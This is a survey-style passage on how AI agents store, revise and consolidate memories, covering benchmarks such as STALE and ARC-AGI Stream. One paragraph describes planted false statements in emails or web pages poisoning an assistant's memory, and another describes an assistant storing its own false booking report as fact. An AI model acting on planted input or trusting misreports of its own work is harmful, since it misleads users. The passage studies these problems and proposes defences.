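Several memory systems for conversational agents also have a language model look for changes of topic or intent. *ES-Mem* (2026) has the model summarise the topic of each turn, then calculates the correlation ρ between the topics of neighbouring turns. The strength of the link is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so if ρ drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the strength falls from 0.83 to 0.05. A sharp fall suggests a boundary, which a second stage adjusts according to the speakers' intent. *HiMem* (2026) starts a new episode if the topic shifts or if intent or emotional state changes abruptly.

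A live agent has a harder task than GPT-3 had with the stories. As *Membox* (2026) points out, the agent must decide whether to continue an episode as each message arrives, before it can see what follows. Suppose a user planning a train journey asks about the weather and then returns to the trains. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (2026) tells its model to split when in doubt, which could produce three episodes. *EnSIMem* (2026) splits only after a sustained shift, so it would probably keep one episode with an irrelevant question in the middle. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) stores the conversation as a tree, so the weather question could be a separate branch within a larger episode about the trip.

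*Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) warns that placing too many boundaries scatters related evidence and placing too few mixes unrelated topics. In its training data, conversations stayed on the same topic about four times as often as they changed topic. A detector that never found a boundary would therefore be right about 80% of the time, so the evaluation also measures the size of the segments.

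### Ending an episode and revising a record

Even a perfect boundary detector would not determine when to revise stored knowledge. Suppose a user mentions a 30-minute commute in January and, after moving house, a 45-minute one in March. EM-LLM would store the two statements in different events and leave both unchanged. If the user asks in April when to leave for work, EM-LLM may retrieve either event or both. Retrieving only the January event has the same effect as a splitting error, even though the boundary was correct.

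A revision can also be necessary where there is no boundary. A user who writes "It takes 30 minutes, sorry, 45" about a commute has corrected a fact within a single episode. Two conversations on different evenings can be separate episodes but contain the same information about the commute, in which case the stored information about it doesn't need to change.

A misplaced event boundary usually does less harm than a wrong revision to stored knowledge, because the original text is kept. If the boundary splits an explanation, the system can still recover both parts by retrieving neighbouring events.

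Some agent systems prepare for the second decision by extracting facts from each episode. *EnSIMem* records the properties of each person or thing, such as a commute time, and links each property to the messages that support it. This makes the January and March figures easy to compare, but the system still needs a rule for whether the later figure replaces the earlier one.

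## Personal assistants whose stored facts go out of date

Many memory systems use a language model to compare each new statement with similar stored records and decide what to change. For example, the model might have to choose between a 30-minute commute stored in January and a 45-minute one mentioned in March. This is easiest when the user announces the change. Often the user only mentions something that implies it, such as a new lease or an injury, and the assistant keeps using the old record.

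### Mem0's four operations

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described memory software that processes each exchange between a user and an assistant. Suppose its memory store contains the record "Commute takes about 30 minutes", and the user writes that they now have to leave earlier because the trip takes 45 minutes. The software handles the message in three steps:

1. A language model reads the latest two messages, the ten before them and a summary of the whole conversation. It writes down any facts worth keeping, in this case "Commute takes 45 minutes".
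2. The software converts the new fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the ten stored records with the most similar embeddings. The 30-minute record should be among them.
3. The language model compares the new fact with those records and chooses one of four operations.

| New fact | Operation | Effect on the memory store |
|---|---|---|
| Plays in an orchestra | Add | Creates a new record |
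| Commutes by train, about 30 minutes | Update | Replaces the commute record with the fuller version |
| Commute takes 45 minutes | Delete | Removes the 30-minute record |
| Gets to work in half an hour | None | Leaves the store as it was |

In the published pseudocode, the delete operation removes the contradicted record but doesn't store the new fact, so the store would contain no commute time after the 45-minute message. The working software may do more than the pseudocode.

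The language model makes this choice without calculating the odds of a new context. It may therefore delete a correct record when the 45 minutes refer to a second office, or keep an outdated one after a house move. In their tests, Chhikara and colleagues told the answering model to prefer the most recent memory when memories conflicted. This gives the right answer after a house move but the wrong one on days when the user goes to the first office.

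In April 2026, Mem0 changed its software to stop updating or deleting stored facts. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased important details and that deletion sometimes removed facts the assistant later needed. In its example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and an assistant that keeps only the new city cannot tell what "your old neighborhood" refers to. The new version stores every extracted fact as a separate record and relies on the search step to rank current information higher. In its documentation, Mem0 tells developers to expect the number of records to grow and suggests expiry dates or periodic cleanup if that becomes a problem.

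The company reports that its score for updated facts on LongMemEval, a test of long-term chat memory, rose from 79.5 to 93.6. The release also changed how the system searches, so the gain may not come from keeping old records. On BEAM, a test with much longer histories, the new version scored 35.7 for resolving contradictions in histories of one million tokens, its lowest score across the ten categories. A system that stores everything still has to choose between conflicting figures when the user asks a question.

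### Zep's dates of validity

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) also keeps old facts, but records when each one was true. It stores a fact as a link between two things, such as a user and a workplace. Each link can hold four timestamps: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when the system marked it as out of date.

Suppose the user writes on 10 March that they moved house on 1 March and now travel for 45 minutes. Zep records the new fact on 10 March and makes it valid from 1 March. A language model then compares it with related facts. If the model finds that the new fact contradicts an old one and their periods overlap, Zep ends the old fact on the date the new one began, so the 30-minute record runs from January to 1 March. If the user asks why the assistant gave bad advice on 5 March, the dates show that the user had already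 moved but Zep had not yet recorded the move.

*Time and Space* (2026) points out that an ordinary timestamp records when a memory was stored, not the period in which the fact is true. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) tracks both times with a different design. Each memory has a permanent identity, and every update adds a dated version instead of overwriting the last one. Links to other memories attach to the identity, so they remain in place after an update.

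Dates help only if the system uses them when it answers. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) argues that Zep ignores time during retrieval. The answering model still receives the dates, because Zep prints each retrieved fact with its period of validity, but the search might return the January fact and miss the March one. Chhikara and colleagues, whose software competes with Zep, report that Zep searches run right after memories were added often failed to produce correct answers, but the same searches worked much better several hours later. During such a delay, a user who has just corrected the assistant could still get the old answer.

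Zep also gives priority to new information whenever two facts conflict. This rule works when a user has moved house, but it means a mistaken message can end an old record just as a correct one can.

### Changes that nobody announces

Both designs work best when a new statement visibly contradicts an old one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in May, tests cases where the contradiction is only implied. In its main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the same user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it implies that the user can't currently cycle to work, so an assistant that then plans a bicycle commute has made a mistake.

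Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. Two conditions define it: the new statement makes the earlier belief invalid, given ordinary knowledge of the world, and nobody has explicitly corrected that belief. The benchmark contains 200 scenarios for each of two types:

- In a same-attribute conflict, both statements concern one property of the user. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland.
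- In a propagated conflict, a change in one property invalidates another. The broken leg changes the user's health, which in turn changes how they can travel.

Propagated conflicts are especially hard for a system that searches by similarity. Mem0's 2025 design compares a new fact with only the ten most similar records, and a message about a broken leg may be more similar to ten notes about sport and health than to the one about the commute. The language model then doesn't receive the commute note, so it can't revise it.

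To build the scenarios, Chao and colleagues had language models write pairs of statements and check that they conflicted only by implication. Members of the research team then reviewed every scenario. Each pair sits in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, most of which have nothing to do with the conflict. Every scenario has three questions, making 1,200 in total:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
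- A false-premise question takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a new cycling route because the user enjoys riding to work.
- An everyday request depends on the new situation without mentioning it. The user might ask for the best way to reach the office tomorrow.

A language model marked the answers. It agreed with human reviewers on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and most of its errors were rejecting answers they accepted. The scores may therefore be slightly too low, particularly for everyday requests, where the model rejected about one in six correct answers.

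The table gives accuracy on same-attribute conflicts first and on propagated conflicts second.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
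| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The first four systems are general models that read the history in their context windows. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of them, but its results depended heavily on how the question was worded. With same-attribute conflicts, it recognised 92% of outdated facts when asked directly, but challenged or corrected only 30% when the question presupposed them. Users are more likely to ask the second kind of question, such as a request for a cycling route, than to ask the assistant whether they still cycle.

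Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini usually didn't help. The model scored 8.7% by itself, and of the five existing memory systems in the test, only LightMem did better. The comparison slightly favours the unaided model, because Chao and colleagues removed irrelevant conversations, but neither of the important ones, to fit the history into the model's context window.

### LightMem's old and new records

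LightMem often retrieved the outdated record but rarely flagged it for an update. When the new information arrived, LightMem retrieved the three most relevant entries, which included the old record in 60.5% of cases. It flagged only 3.3% of those old records. Multiplying the two rates suggests that it flagged the outdated record in about 2% of all cases, so old and new records nearly always stayed in the store together.

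Retrieval was a smaller problem. The 20 retrieved memories included the new information for 77.5% of direct and false-premise questions. Even when they did, LightMem answered 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise questions incorrectly. The old record also came first in the search results for more than 80% of these questions, as one would expect when the question mentions the old fact.

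In one scenario, a user who had lived in Seattle for years mentioned settling into a new home in Austin. LightMem answered correctly when asked directly whether the user still lived in Seattle. But when asked for neighbourhood resources as if the user still lived there, the Seattle record ranked first, the highest-ranked Austin record came tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle.

Models that read the whole history may have a similar weakness. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen models and found little between the new conversation and the old one, which suggests that the models did not reconcile them before the question arrived. When the models answered everyday requests correctly, they tended to attend relatively more to the new conversation, but these measurements cannot show that the attention caused the correct answers.

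### CUPMEM's decisions at the time of writing

Chao and colleagues built a system, CUPMEM, to settle conflicts when new information arrives instead of when the user asks a question. It sorts memories into ten areas of life, such as health, location and transport, each with several slots. One slot in the transport area holds how the user currently commutes.

When the user mentions the broken leg, CUPMEM records a limitation in the health area. It then searches three places for old records that the injury might affect: the health area, other areas that common sense connects to health, and a limited sample of everything else. It finds the cycling record because health is connected to transport, even though the two messages share no subject.

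A language model then decides whether to keep the old record, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. The user mentioned a broken leg but not how they now get to work, so CUPMEM can archive the cycling record and mark the present commute as unknown. Mem0's four operations can't do this because they have no way to record that an old fact has become doubtful without a new one to replace it. If someone later asks for a cycling route, CUPMEM checks the assumption behind the question against these decisions before it answers.

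CUPMEM scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini as its language model, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. It improved most on false-premise questions, from zero to 78% for same-attribute conflicts and 75% for propagated ones. It scored much lower on everyday requests, at 32% and 43%. CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per history to run, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

The same researchers designed CUPMEM and the benchmark. They say they fixed the list of areas and slots before the evaluation, without using the benchmark's scenarios. But they knew which kind of failure the benchmark would measure, and they describe CUPMEM as a prototype for addressing that failure. The slots also limit what CUPMEM can represent. The commuting slot normally holds one current value, which suits someone who stops cycling but not someone who cycles to one office and drives to another.

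The memory systems in the table all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so their scores don't show how well they could do with a stronger model. The best general model, by contrast, dated from February 2026. The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026, and the models differed so much that later ones may not have the same weaknesses to the same degree.

### Facts that have not changed

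Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, so the benchmark cannot detect when a system discards records that are still correct. Any answer to a direct question passes if it acknowledges that the old fact may no longer hold. An assistant that always replied "that may have changed" would probably pass all 400 direct questions, but it would be useless to a user whose circumstances had not changed.

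CUPMEM may do well on direct and false-premise questions because it correctly identifies outdated records, or because it doubts too many records. Its weaker scores on everyday requests fit either explanation. Adding an equal number of scenarios in which the old fact still held would help show which is correct.

Some of the changes are also less certain than the labels imply. In one example of a propagated conflict, a user says they have got used to life in Portland and later mentions finding a desert scorpion in a boot after the heat drove it indoors. The intended answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday, in which case the home record would still be correct. A careful assistant would consider this possibility and perhaps ask whether the user has moved.

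STALE also doesn't test what happens when the old situation returns. Chao and colleagues dated each question so that the new state would still apply. No question covers the commute a year after the broken leg, when the user may be cycling again. CUPMEM archives the old record instead of erasing it, so a later message could bring it back.

False premises are also harder to judge when an earlier situation returns. In STALE, an outside evaluator asks the false-premise questions and refers to "the user". If the user personally asks for a cycling route six months after the injury, the request is evidence that the leg has healed. An assistant that refuses to plan the route because of the old injury is then relying on a different outdated fact.

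Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their dialogues are artificial and that each contains only one change. Real changes can be gradual or repeated, and can affect several facts at once. Most of the background conversations come from another data set and don't belong to the same invented person, so real histories may contain more clues, both helpful and misleading.

### Several versions in one search result

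A simpler failure occurs when the assistant has stored both versions of a fact and the search returns the wrong one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as athletes' teams and politicians' offices. The questions asked for the current value, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan now rides for when the store contained both Bora-Hansgrohe and TotalEnergies.

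Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test facts. Both statements name Sagan, so they match the question about equally well. Ranking the more recent of the two best matches first raised the share of correct top results from 46% to 93%.

But this simple fix left the old version in the text that the answering model received, and it made one of the two models tested less accurate. Murshed also compared two methods that returned the same top result for every question. One kept only what it judged to be the current version of each fact, while the other kept every version. When the text showed no dates, the first method's accuracy was 30 percentage points higher with one model and 66 points higher with the other. An assistant that keeps every version, as Mem0's now does, therefore needs to show the dates or remove old versions from the results before it answers.

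To remove outdated facts, the system must recognise when two statements describe the same fact, which becomes difficult when people use shorter names. A method that matched names exactly found the current value 97% of the time when every statement gave the person's full name, but only 17% of the time when later statements used forms such as "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard". It treated most of the later statements as unrelated to the earlier ones, which is a splitting error. The success rate of a method that compared whole statements by similarity fell from 86% to 51%.

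A method that approximately matched short names to a list of known people reached 71%. Also applying this matching to the question, while keeping every version in the store, raised this to 83%. Many of the failures therefore came from not recognising a name, a problem database engineers have studied for decades.

These are public facts in simple template sentences, but a personal assistant would have to match vaguer expressions such as "the new place" or "my usual train". Murshed also ran Graphiti, the engine inside Zep. Graphiti marked old facts as invalid when new ones arrived, but its default search ignored those marks. This agrees with the criticism in *Beyond Dialogue Time*.

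Other systems resolve conflicts between old and new facts at different times. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes APEX-MEM, which only adds records and resolves changes when a question arrives, and MemStrata, which applies a fixed rule for replacing old facts. A-TMA labels memories as current, historical or part of a transition, and its evaluation measures failures in storage, retrieval and answering separately. A similar evaluation would have attributed many of LightMem's failures to storage, because the system did not revise the old record, and at least some of Graphiti's to retrieval.

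### Temporary, mistaken and planted statements

An assistant that revises its records more readily will catch more real changes, but it will also overwrite more correct records. For example, a user who writes "45 minutes to get in today" is probably describing a delay. If the extraction step drops the word "today", the entry will look like a new usual commute time, and under a rule that favours recent information, it will override months of consistent evidence.

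Some designers guard against this by requiring explicit evidence. *Uni-Mem* (2026) instructs the model to update a record only when new information explicitly corrects or replaces the same fact, and to create a new record otherwise. The prompt in *DyadMem* (2026) allows the model to delete a memory only if new information explicitly replaces, corrects or contradicts it, a new record absorbs it, or there is an explicit instruction to forget it. It also requires new records to be durable, which should exclude one morning's delay, and tells the model to prefer no change when the evidence is insufficient.

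Both rules, read literally, would leave the cycling record in place after the broken leg, because the user never mentioned cycling. This caution protects accurate records from careless remarks, but it also causes the failures that STALE measures. CUPMEM's "unknown" label is a useful compromise because it lets the assistant stop relying on the old fact without committing to a new one. The assistant can then ask the user when the answer matters.

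The assistant could store an expected end date for temporary changes. One prompt used to build STALE has a model estimate how long a new state will last, such as six weeks for a condition with a stated duration and far into the future for a move to another city. If an assistant saved such an estimate with its record of the broken leg, it could check after a few months whether the user was cycling again.

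How much a statement should change the stored record also depends on its source. Suppose there is a 5% prior probability that the user's commute has changed, and that a real change would produce a message about a 45-minute trip 90% of the time. If the user sends such a message only 1% of the time when nothing has changed, through a slip or a joke, the message raises the probability of a change to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.0095), or 83%. Suppose instead that the message comes from a group chat where several people discuss their journeys, and that such a message would appear 20% of the time even if the user's commute had not changed. The probability is then 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.19), or 19%, which is too low to justify replacing the record.

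The assistant's own statements also need a source label. Mem0's 2026 version stores what the assistant says with the same weight as what the user says. In Mem0's example, an assistant reports that it booked a flight for 3 March. Storing this report is useful if the booking succeeded, but if it failed, the assistant may later treat its own false report as evidence. A question based on an old fact can cause a similar problem. If the extraction step turns a request for a cycling route into "User cycles to work", the system stores the outdated belief again with a new date.

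Deliberate deception is a more serious version of this problem. Assistants read emails, shared documents and web pages that other people control, and a false statement in one of them could become a stored fact that affects later sessions. Someone who plants such a statement will do so whether or not it is true, so an assistant that knew this would calculate a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the probability of a change at 5%. Ten documents repeating the statement would add no evidence if the same person wrote them all. A rule that favours the latest information doesn't distinguish planted statements from honest ones.

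A system is therefore safer if it keeps text from outside sources separate from what the user has said, and asks the user before changing an important record. It also needs a way to undo bad changes. Zep keeps the original messages and links each fact to the message it came from, so an operator who discovers an unreliable source can find the facts that came from it. An old record can also be restored if the system marked it as invalid instead of deleting it.

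Overwriting can damage records unrelated to the new information. Murshed tested a reimplementation of ERASE, a method that rewrites stored entries when new information arrives. The reimplementation corrected the outdated entry, but with the smaller of two language models it also changed a neighbouring fact.

### Separate memories for separate users

Separate user accounts are an easy way to prevent many merging errors. Mem0 attaches a user identifier to memories and, according to its documentation, links people, places and other named things only across the same user's memories. *DyadMem* likewise uses a prompt that revises one user's memory at a time. If two partners have separate accounts, one person's 45-minute commute cannot replace the other's 30-minute one.

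The identifier marks which context an input belongs to, as task labels do in continual-learning experiments, but it can be wrong. When partners share an account or speak to the same device, the system receives both people's statements under one identifier. Zep also records who wrote each message, which helps only if each person is identified correctly.

Accounts also don't separate the different contexts of one person's life. A user with two offices has one account and two correct commute times. Zep helps a little because it stores the user's link to each office separately and looks for duplicates only among links between the same two things. But its check for contradictions covers a wider range of related facts, so the language model still has to recognise that both commute times can be current. Assistants can also confuse the people a user mentions. If a user has a brother and a colleague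 both called Sam, an assistant that matches first names may record the brother's new job as the colleague's.

Keeping users' accounts strictly separate can leave records out of date. If one partner tells the assistant that the household has moved, the other partner's account still contains the old address and commute. Copying the new address would correct the other account but also disclose one user's information to another. The assistant should ask permission before copying it, particularly because the partners may no longer live together.

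## Agents that keep rewriting their own lessons

A personal assistant mostly stores facts about its user. An agent that carries out tasks, such as buying products on a website, can also store lessons about how to do them. Researchers call this consolidation, which means rewriting individual experiences into shorter, more general stored knowledge. It usually works as a loop:

1. The agent attempts a task with its stored lessons in the context window.
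2. A language model reads a record of the attempt together with the existing lessons.
3. The model adds new lessons, deletes old ones or rewrites them to take account of the attempt.
4. The agent uses the updated lessons in its next task.

In the third step, the model has to judge whether to use the attempt to refine an old lesson or to write a new one for a different kind of task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that such lessons often help at first but become less useful as updates continue. In some tests, the agent eventually did worse than it had with no memory, even though every update drew on a correct solution.

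### Tests on chores, shopping and grid puzzles

Zhang and colleagues used several established benchmarks. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores in a text-based simulation, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In ScienceWorld it carries out simple experiments, in WebShop it buys a product that matches a description, and in AppWorld it operates simulated apps. On ScienceWorld, the agent's score peaked at around step 20 and then declined until step 100. On WebShop, a system that condenses attempts into workflows scored 0.64 after 8 examples but 0.20 after 128, which is what an agent with no memory scored.

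These benchmarks make it hard to see where a bad lesson came from, so the researchers also built a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI Stream. Each puzzle shows grids of coloured shapes before and after a change, and the agent writes a program that makes the same change to new grids. Every puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting shapes with one of seven operations. For example, the program might have to select the shapes inside a frame and recolour them. Puzzles with the same selection rule form a family. The researchers know each puzzle's family, so they can tell when a lesson mixes two families.

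In one test, GPT-5.4 first solved all 19 puzzles without memory. It then went through the same puzzles ten times with the correct solutions supplied, updating its lessons after each puzzle. Afterwards it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead condensed all 19 solutions in a single update, it still solved nearly all the puzzles. The gap was smaller when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times. On average, the model solved 56% of the puzzles after puzzle-by-puzzle updates and 70% after a single update.

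The starting score of 100% probably exaggerates the damage. A larger test used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory, and the model averaged 58.5% on them. If it had reliably solved the original 19, the average would have been at least 79%. The average barely changed after one pass of updates, to 55.1%, but fell to 38.5% after ten.

The average after one pass hides the fact that the lessons had made some puzzles easier and left others that GPT-5.4 could no longer solve. It now failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs, so the average implies that it solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Bad luck can't explain the repeated failures, because a model with a 50% chance of solving a puzzle would fail it ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time.

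### What the ablation isolates

Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the update at a time to find out which part lowers accuracy. GPT-5.4 updated its memory after every puzzle, and the table gives its accuracy at step 400. Without memory, it scored 38.6%.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons in place | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
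| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw attempts and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Letting the model rewrite existing lessons lowered accuracy by about 21 points. A version that prevented this but was otherwise identical to the standard one scored 64.0%. Deletion was useful, since removing it as well reduced accuracy to 50.0%. The add-only version with visible lessons improved so little on the standard one because it prevented useful deletion as well as harmful rewriting.

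Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy from 50.0% to 70.0%. When the model can't see its earlier lessons, a mistake in one of them can't affect how it interprets the next attempt.

The remaining gap of 6.6 points between hidden lessons and raw attempts may come mostly from replacing code with words, rather than from the first condensing step itself. The raw attempts in the table contained program code, while raw attempts in ordinary language scored 70.4%, almost the same as the hidden lessons.

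The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The first and last rows are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 3.1 points, but Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for the middle three. The difference between 43.2% and 50.0% could be due to chance.

Small losses compound when a model repeatedly rewrites its own lessons. If each update has a 99% chance of preserving a detail, that detail has a 61% chance of surviving 50 updates but only a 2% chance of surviving 400. The model can recover a lost detail only by going back to the original attempts, because the previous version of the lesson no longer contains it.

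The effect of hiding old lessons also depended on the number of updates. With eight puzzles per update, and so only 50 updates, hiding them no longer helped. Old lessons can mislead the model, but it also uses them to see where new material belongs. Without them it couldn't remove duplicates, so it accumulated nearly five times as many entries and filled the context window before step 400.

Padding the prompt with other puzzles, to as many as 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four points, so prompt length does not explain the decline. Stronger models also declined when used in a coding agent that could freely inspect, revise and delete its memory. GPT-5.5 peaked at 80% and finished at 68%, below the 78% it scored without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% and finished at 48%, still above its 40% without memory. Zhang and colleagues also report declines in seven published memory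 systems, but they measured each decline from the system's best score, and random variation alone would produce some decline on that measure.

### Three ways that lessons go wrong

One fault is wrong grouping, in which the model combines attempts that have little in common. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, which covered all six families, one memory store contained a single lesson, which was to treat the largest shape as a frame, keep only the shapes inside it and hollow them out. This procedure for one family had replaced what the model had learned about the others. A new puzzle then required the program to erase every shape of one colour. GPT-5.4 solved all ten test grids without memory and none with the lesson.

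GPT-5.4 could tell the families apart given enough time. When it could choose which attempts to keep, it stored examples of all six families, but only after 71 updates and 568 examples. When it had to condense eight new examples at every update, it often combined examples from different families.

Overgeneralising removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. In one experiment, GPT-5-mini took a lesson about recolouring the largest shape and rewrote it 50 times. The first version referred to maximum size, but the last referred only to the maximum of an unspecified numerical attribute.

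The same fault spread through an ALFWorld memory store that GPT-5.4 wrote and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated 200 times. An early version included the useful advice that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. The final version lacked this advice, and 21 of its 38 lessons were to light the target with a desk lamp, which helps only when the task is to examine something under a lamp, as in one of every six tests. An agent based on Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones, and 19 without memory.

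The third fault, overfitting, appears when the range of tasks is too narrow. After repeated updates on puzzles from one family, performance remained stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, one lesson about heating objects was to put the hot mug straight into the cabinet, although other heating tasks required a countertop or a shelf.

A usefulness score can make a bad lesson look reliable. One system counted votes for each lesson but didn't reset the count when a new lesson replaced the old one. Its top entry started as specific advice about examining an object and ended as advice to prioritise actions that advance the current goal. By then it had 99 votes, most of them from before the final wording appeared.

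### Why a summary can be hard to revise

When an agent rewrites a lesson to fit its latest task, it can remove information it will need later. In one puzzle run, the first version of a lesson about frames was that the shapes inside might need mirroring. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the last replaced recolouring with moving the shapes. All three operations were valid. A model could have recovered the first two from the original attempts, but not from the last version of the lesson, which left them out.

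Nagy and Orban (2017), in *Episodic memory for continual model learning*, give a general reason for this problem. A summary keeps what matters under the learner's current model of the world, and a different model usually needs different information. Suppose an assistant has recorded five commutes of 30 minutes and five of 45, but has kept only the number of trips, their average (37.5 minutes) and their standard deviation (7.5 minutes). Trips to a single office with unusually variable traffic could produce the same summary, so the assistant can't tell from it whether there were two offices.

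Nagy and Orban simulated a learner that sorts numbers into clusters without knowing how many clusters exist. After each observation, it discards the data and keeps only the summary for its best current model. Bayesian inference favours the simpler model until there is enough evidence for a more complex one, and a single odd observation is rarely enough. The learner therefore absorbs the odd observation into an existing cluster. When another arrives, the learner can no longer combine it with the first as evidence for a new cluster, so it may never add the missing one.

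A buffer with room for one or two observations greatly reduced the problem. The learner kept an observation if it changed the estimated cluster positions by more than a set amount. In simulated streams of only 12 observations, the buffer doubled the chance of correctly moving from two clusters to three. Keeping the latest observations, regardless of how much they changed the estimates, was less effective because the informative ones did not always arrive together.

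Nagy and Orban showed this only for a simple statistical model with up to three clusters, where surprise was easy to measure. A buffer that favours surprising data would also keep the mistyped 300-minute commute. But their result suggests that an agent may be able to revise its lessons without keeping everything, as long as it keeps the attempts its current lessons explain badly.

### The case for general lessons

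Keeping every attempt takes more and more compute if the agent reads them all before each task. If each task adds 100 tokens to the memory store, the agent has to read 100,000 tokens per task after 1,000 tasks, and will have read about 50 million in total. Retrieving at most 1,000 tokens per task would limit the total to about one million. Lists of lessons have the same problem if they keep growing.

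*Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) compares ACE, which supplies its whole list of lessons for every question, with a system that links related lessons and retrieves only a limited number. On one set of financial questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5, the retrieval system used about 20 million tokens to build its memory and ACE used 131 million. Accuracy was 81% with the retrieval system and 85% with ACE. On a second set, the retrieval system again used far fewer tokens, but its accuracy was 75%, the same as before it had learned anything, while ACE reached 78%. The results are preliminary, and the retrieval system still has to read an index that grows with the number of lessons.

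Raw attempts may also be of little help with combinations the agent hasn't met. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, analyse a system with fixed weights that has to combine pairs of concepts. They assume that it answers correctly for any pair in its memory store and has at most some fixed accuracy, *a*, on the rest. To reach an overall accuracy of *t*, it must then have stored at least this share of all possible pairs:

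(*t* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If *a* is 50% and the target is 90%, the system has to store 80% of the pairs, or 3,960. With 200 concepts it has to store 15,920. A learner that trains its weights on the examples may need far fewer examples if the rule for combining concepts is simple, because the number depends on the rule's complexity.

The argument depends on the assumption about *a*. If the fixed model can work out the rule from a few retrieved examples, or from a written lesson that states it, its accuracy on new pairs may already reach the target, in which case the result no longer applies. The theorem is therefore a better argument for extracting rules than for storing them in weights. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping attempts in an external store and moving knowledge into the weights only when the lasting benefit justifies the cost and risk. They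 haven't tested this design on a leading model.

### Interference during retrieval

An external memory store avoids the forgetting that training can cause in a model's weights, but old and new records still compete for space in the context window. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that using external memory moves interference from the weights to retrieval. The system may retrieve a misleading record, or a less useful one in place of a better one, and the right record may become harder to find as the store grows.

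They tested an agent on pairs of related tasks, with 200 training examples of each task. In ALFWorld, the agent first learned to put an object somewhere, and then learned to clean an object before putting it there. In BabyAI, a simulated grid world, the second task was to find an object. One version of the agent stored whole attempts, and the other stored short lessons from each attempt. The table gives the success rate on the second task of each pair.

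| Benchmark and type of memory | Trained on the second task only | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, whole attempts | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| ALFWorld, lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| BabyAI, whole attempts | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| BabyAI, lessons | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Records of whole attempts were more useful when all the experience came from the same task. Records from the earlier task were harmful, probably because a record of putting a bowl in the fridge looks relevant but omits the cleaning step. The lessons, such as advice to check countertops first, applied to both tasks. In ALFWorld, however, the two types of memory ended with almost the same results, so much of the lessons' apparent advantage in transfer came from their lower starting point.

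These results are compatible with the puzzle experiments. In this study, the model wrote lessons from one attempt at a time, so errors had less chance to build up through repeated rewriting. The agent also received only one retrieved record, whereas Zhang and colleagues put the whole memory store in the context window. Together, the studies suggest that general lessons can be valuable if the system doesn't keep rewriting them.

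Hu and colleagues also found a clear case of forgetting without deletion. In BabyAI, storing each lesson separately improved performance on the second task by 15 points but reduced it on the first by 10. The second task had filled the store with nearly identical advice about searching a grid, and the system often retrieved this advice instead of the older lessons. When the system stored the lessons from each attempt as a single bundle, performance on the first task didn't fall. The study used only one pair of tasks in each environment and two runs per condition, so the sizes of these effects may not hold elsewhere.

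### Delayed consolidation with the sources kept

Consolidating less often can reduce the damage. In ARC-AGI Stream, updating after every 32 puzzles instead of every puzzle raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 43.2% to 59.0%, still well below the 76.6% for raw attempts. With less frequent updates, the model had more examples of each puzzle family to compare and rewrote its lessons fewer times.

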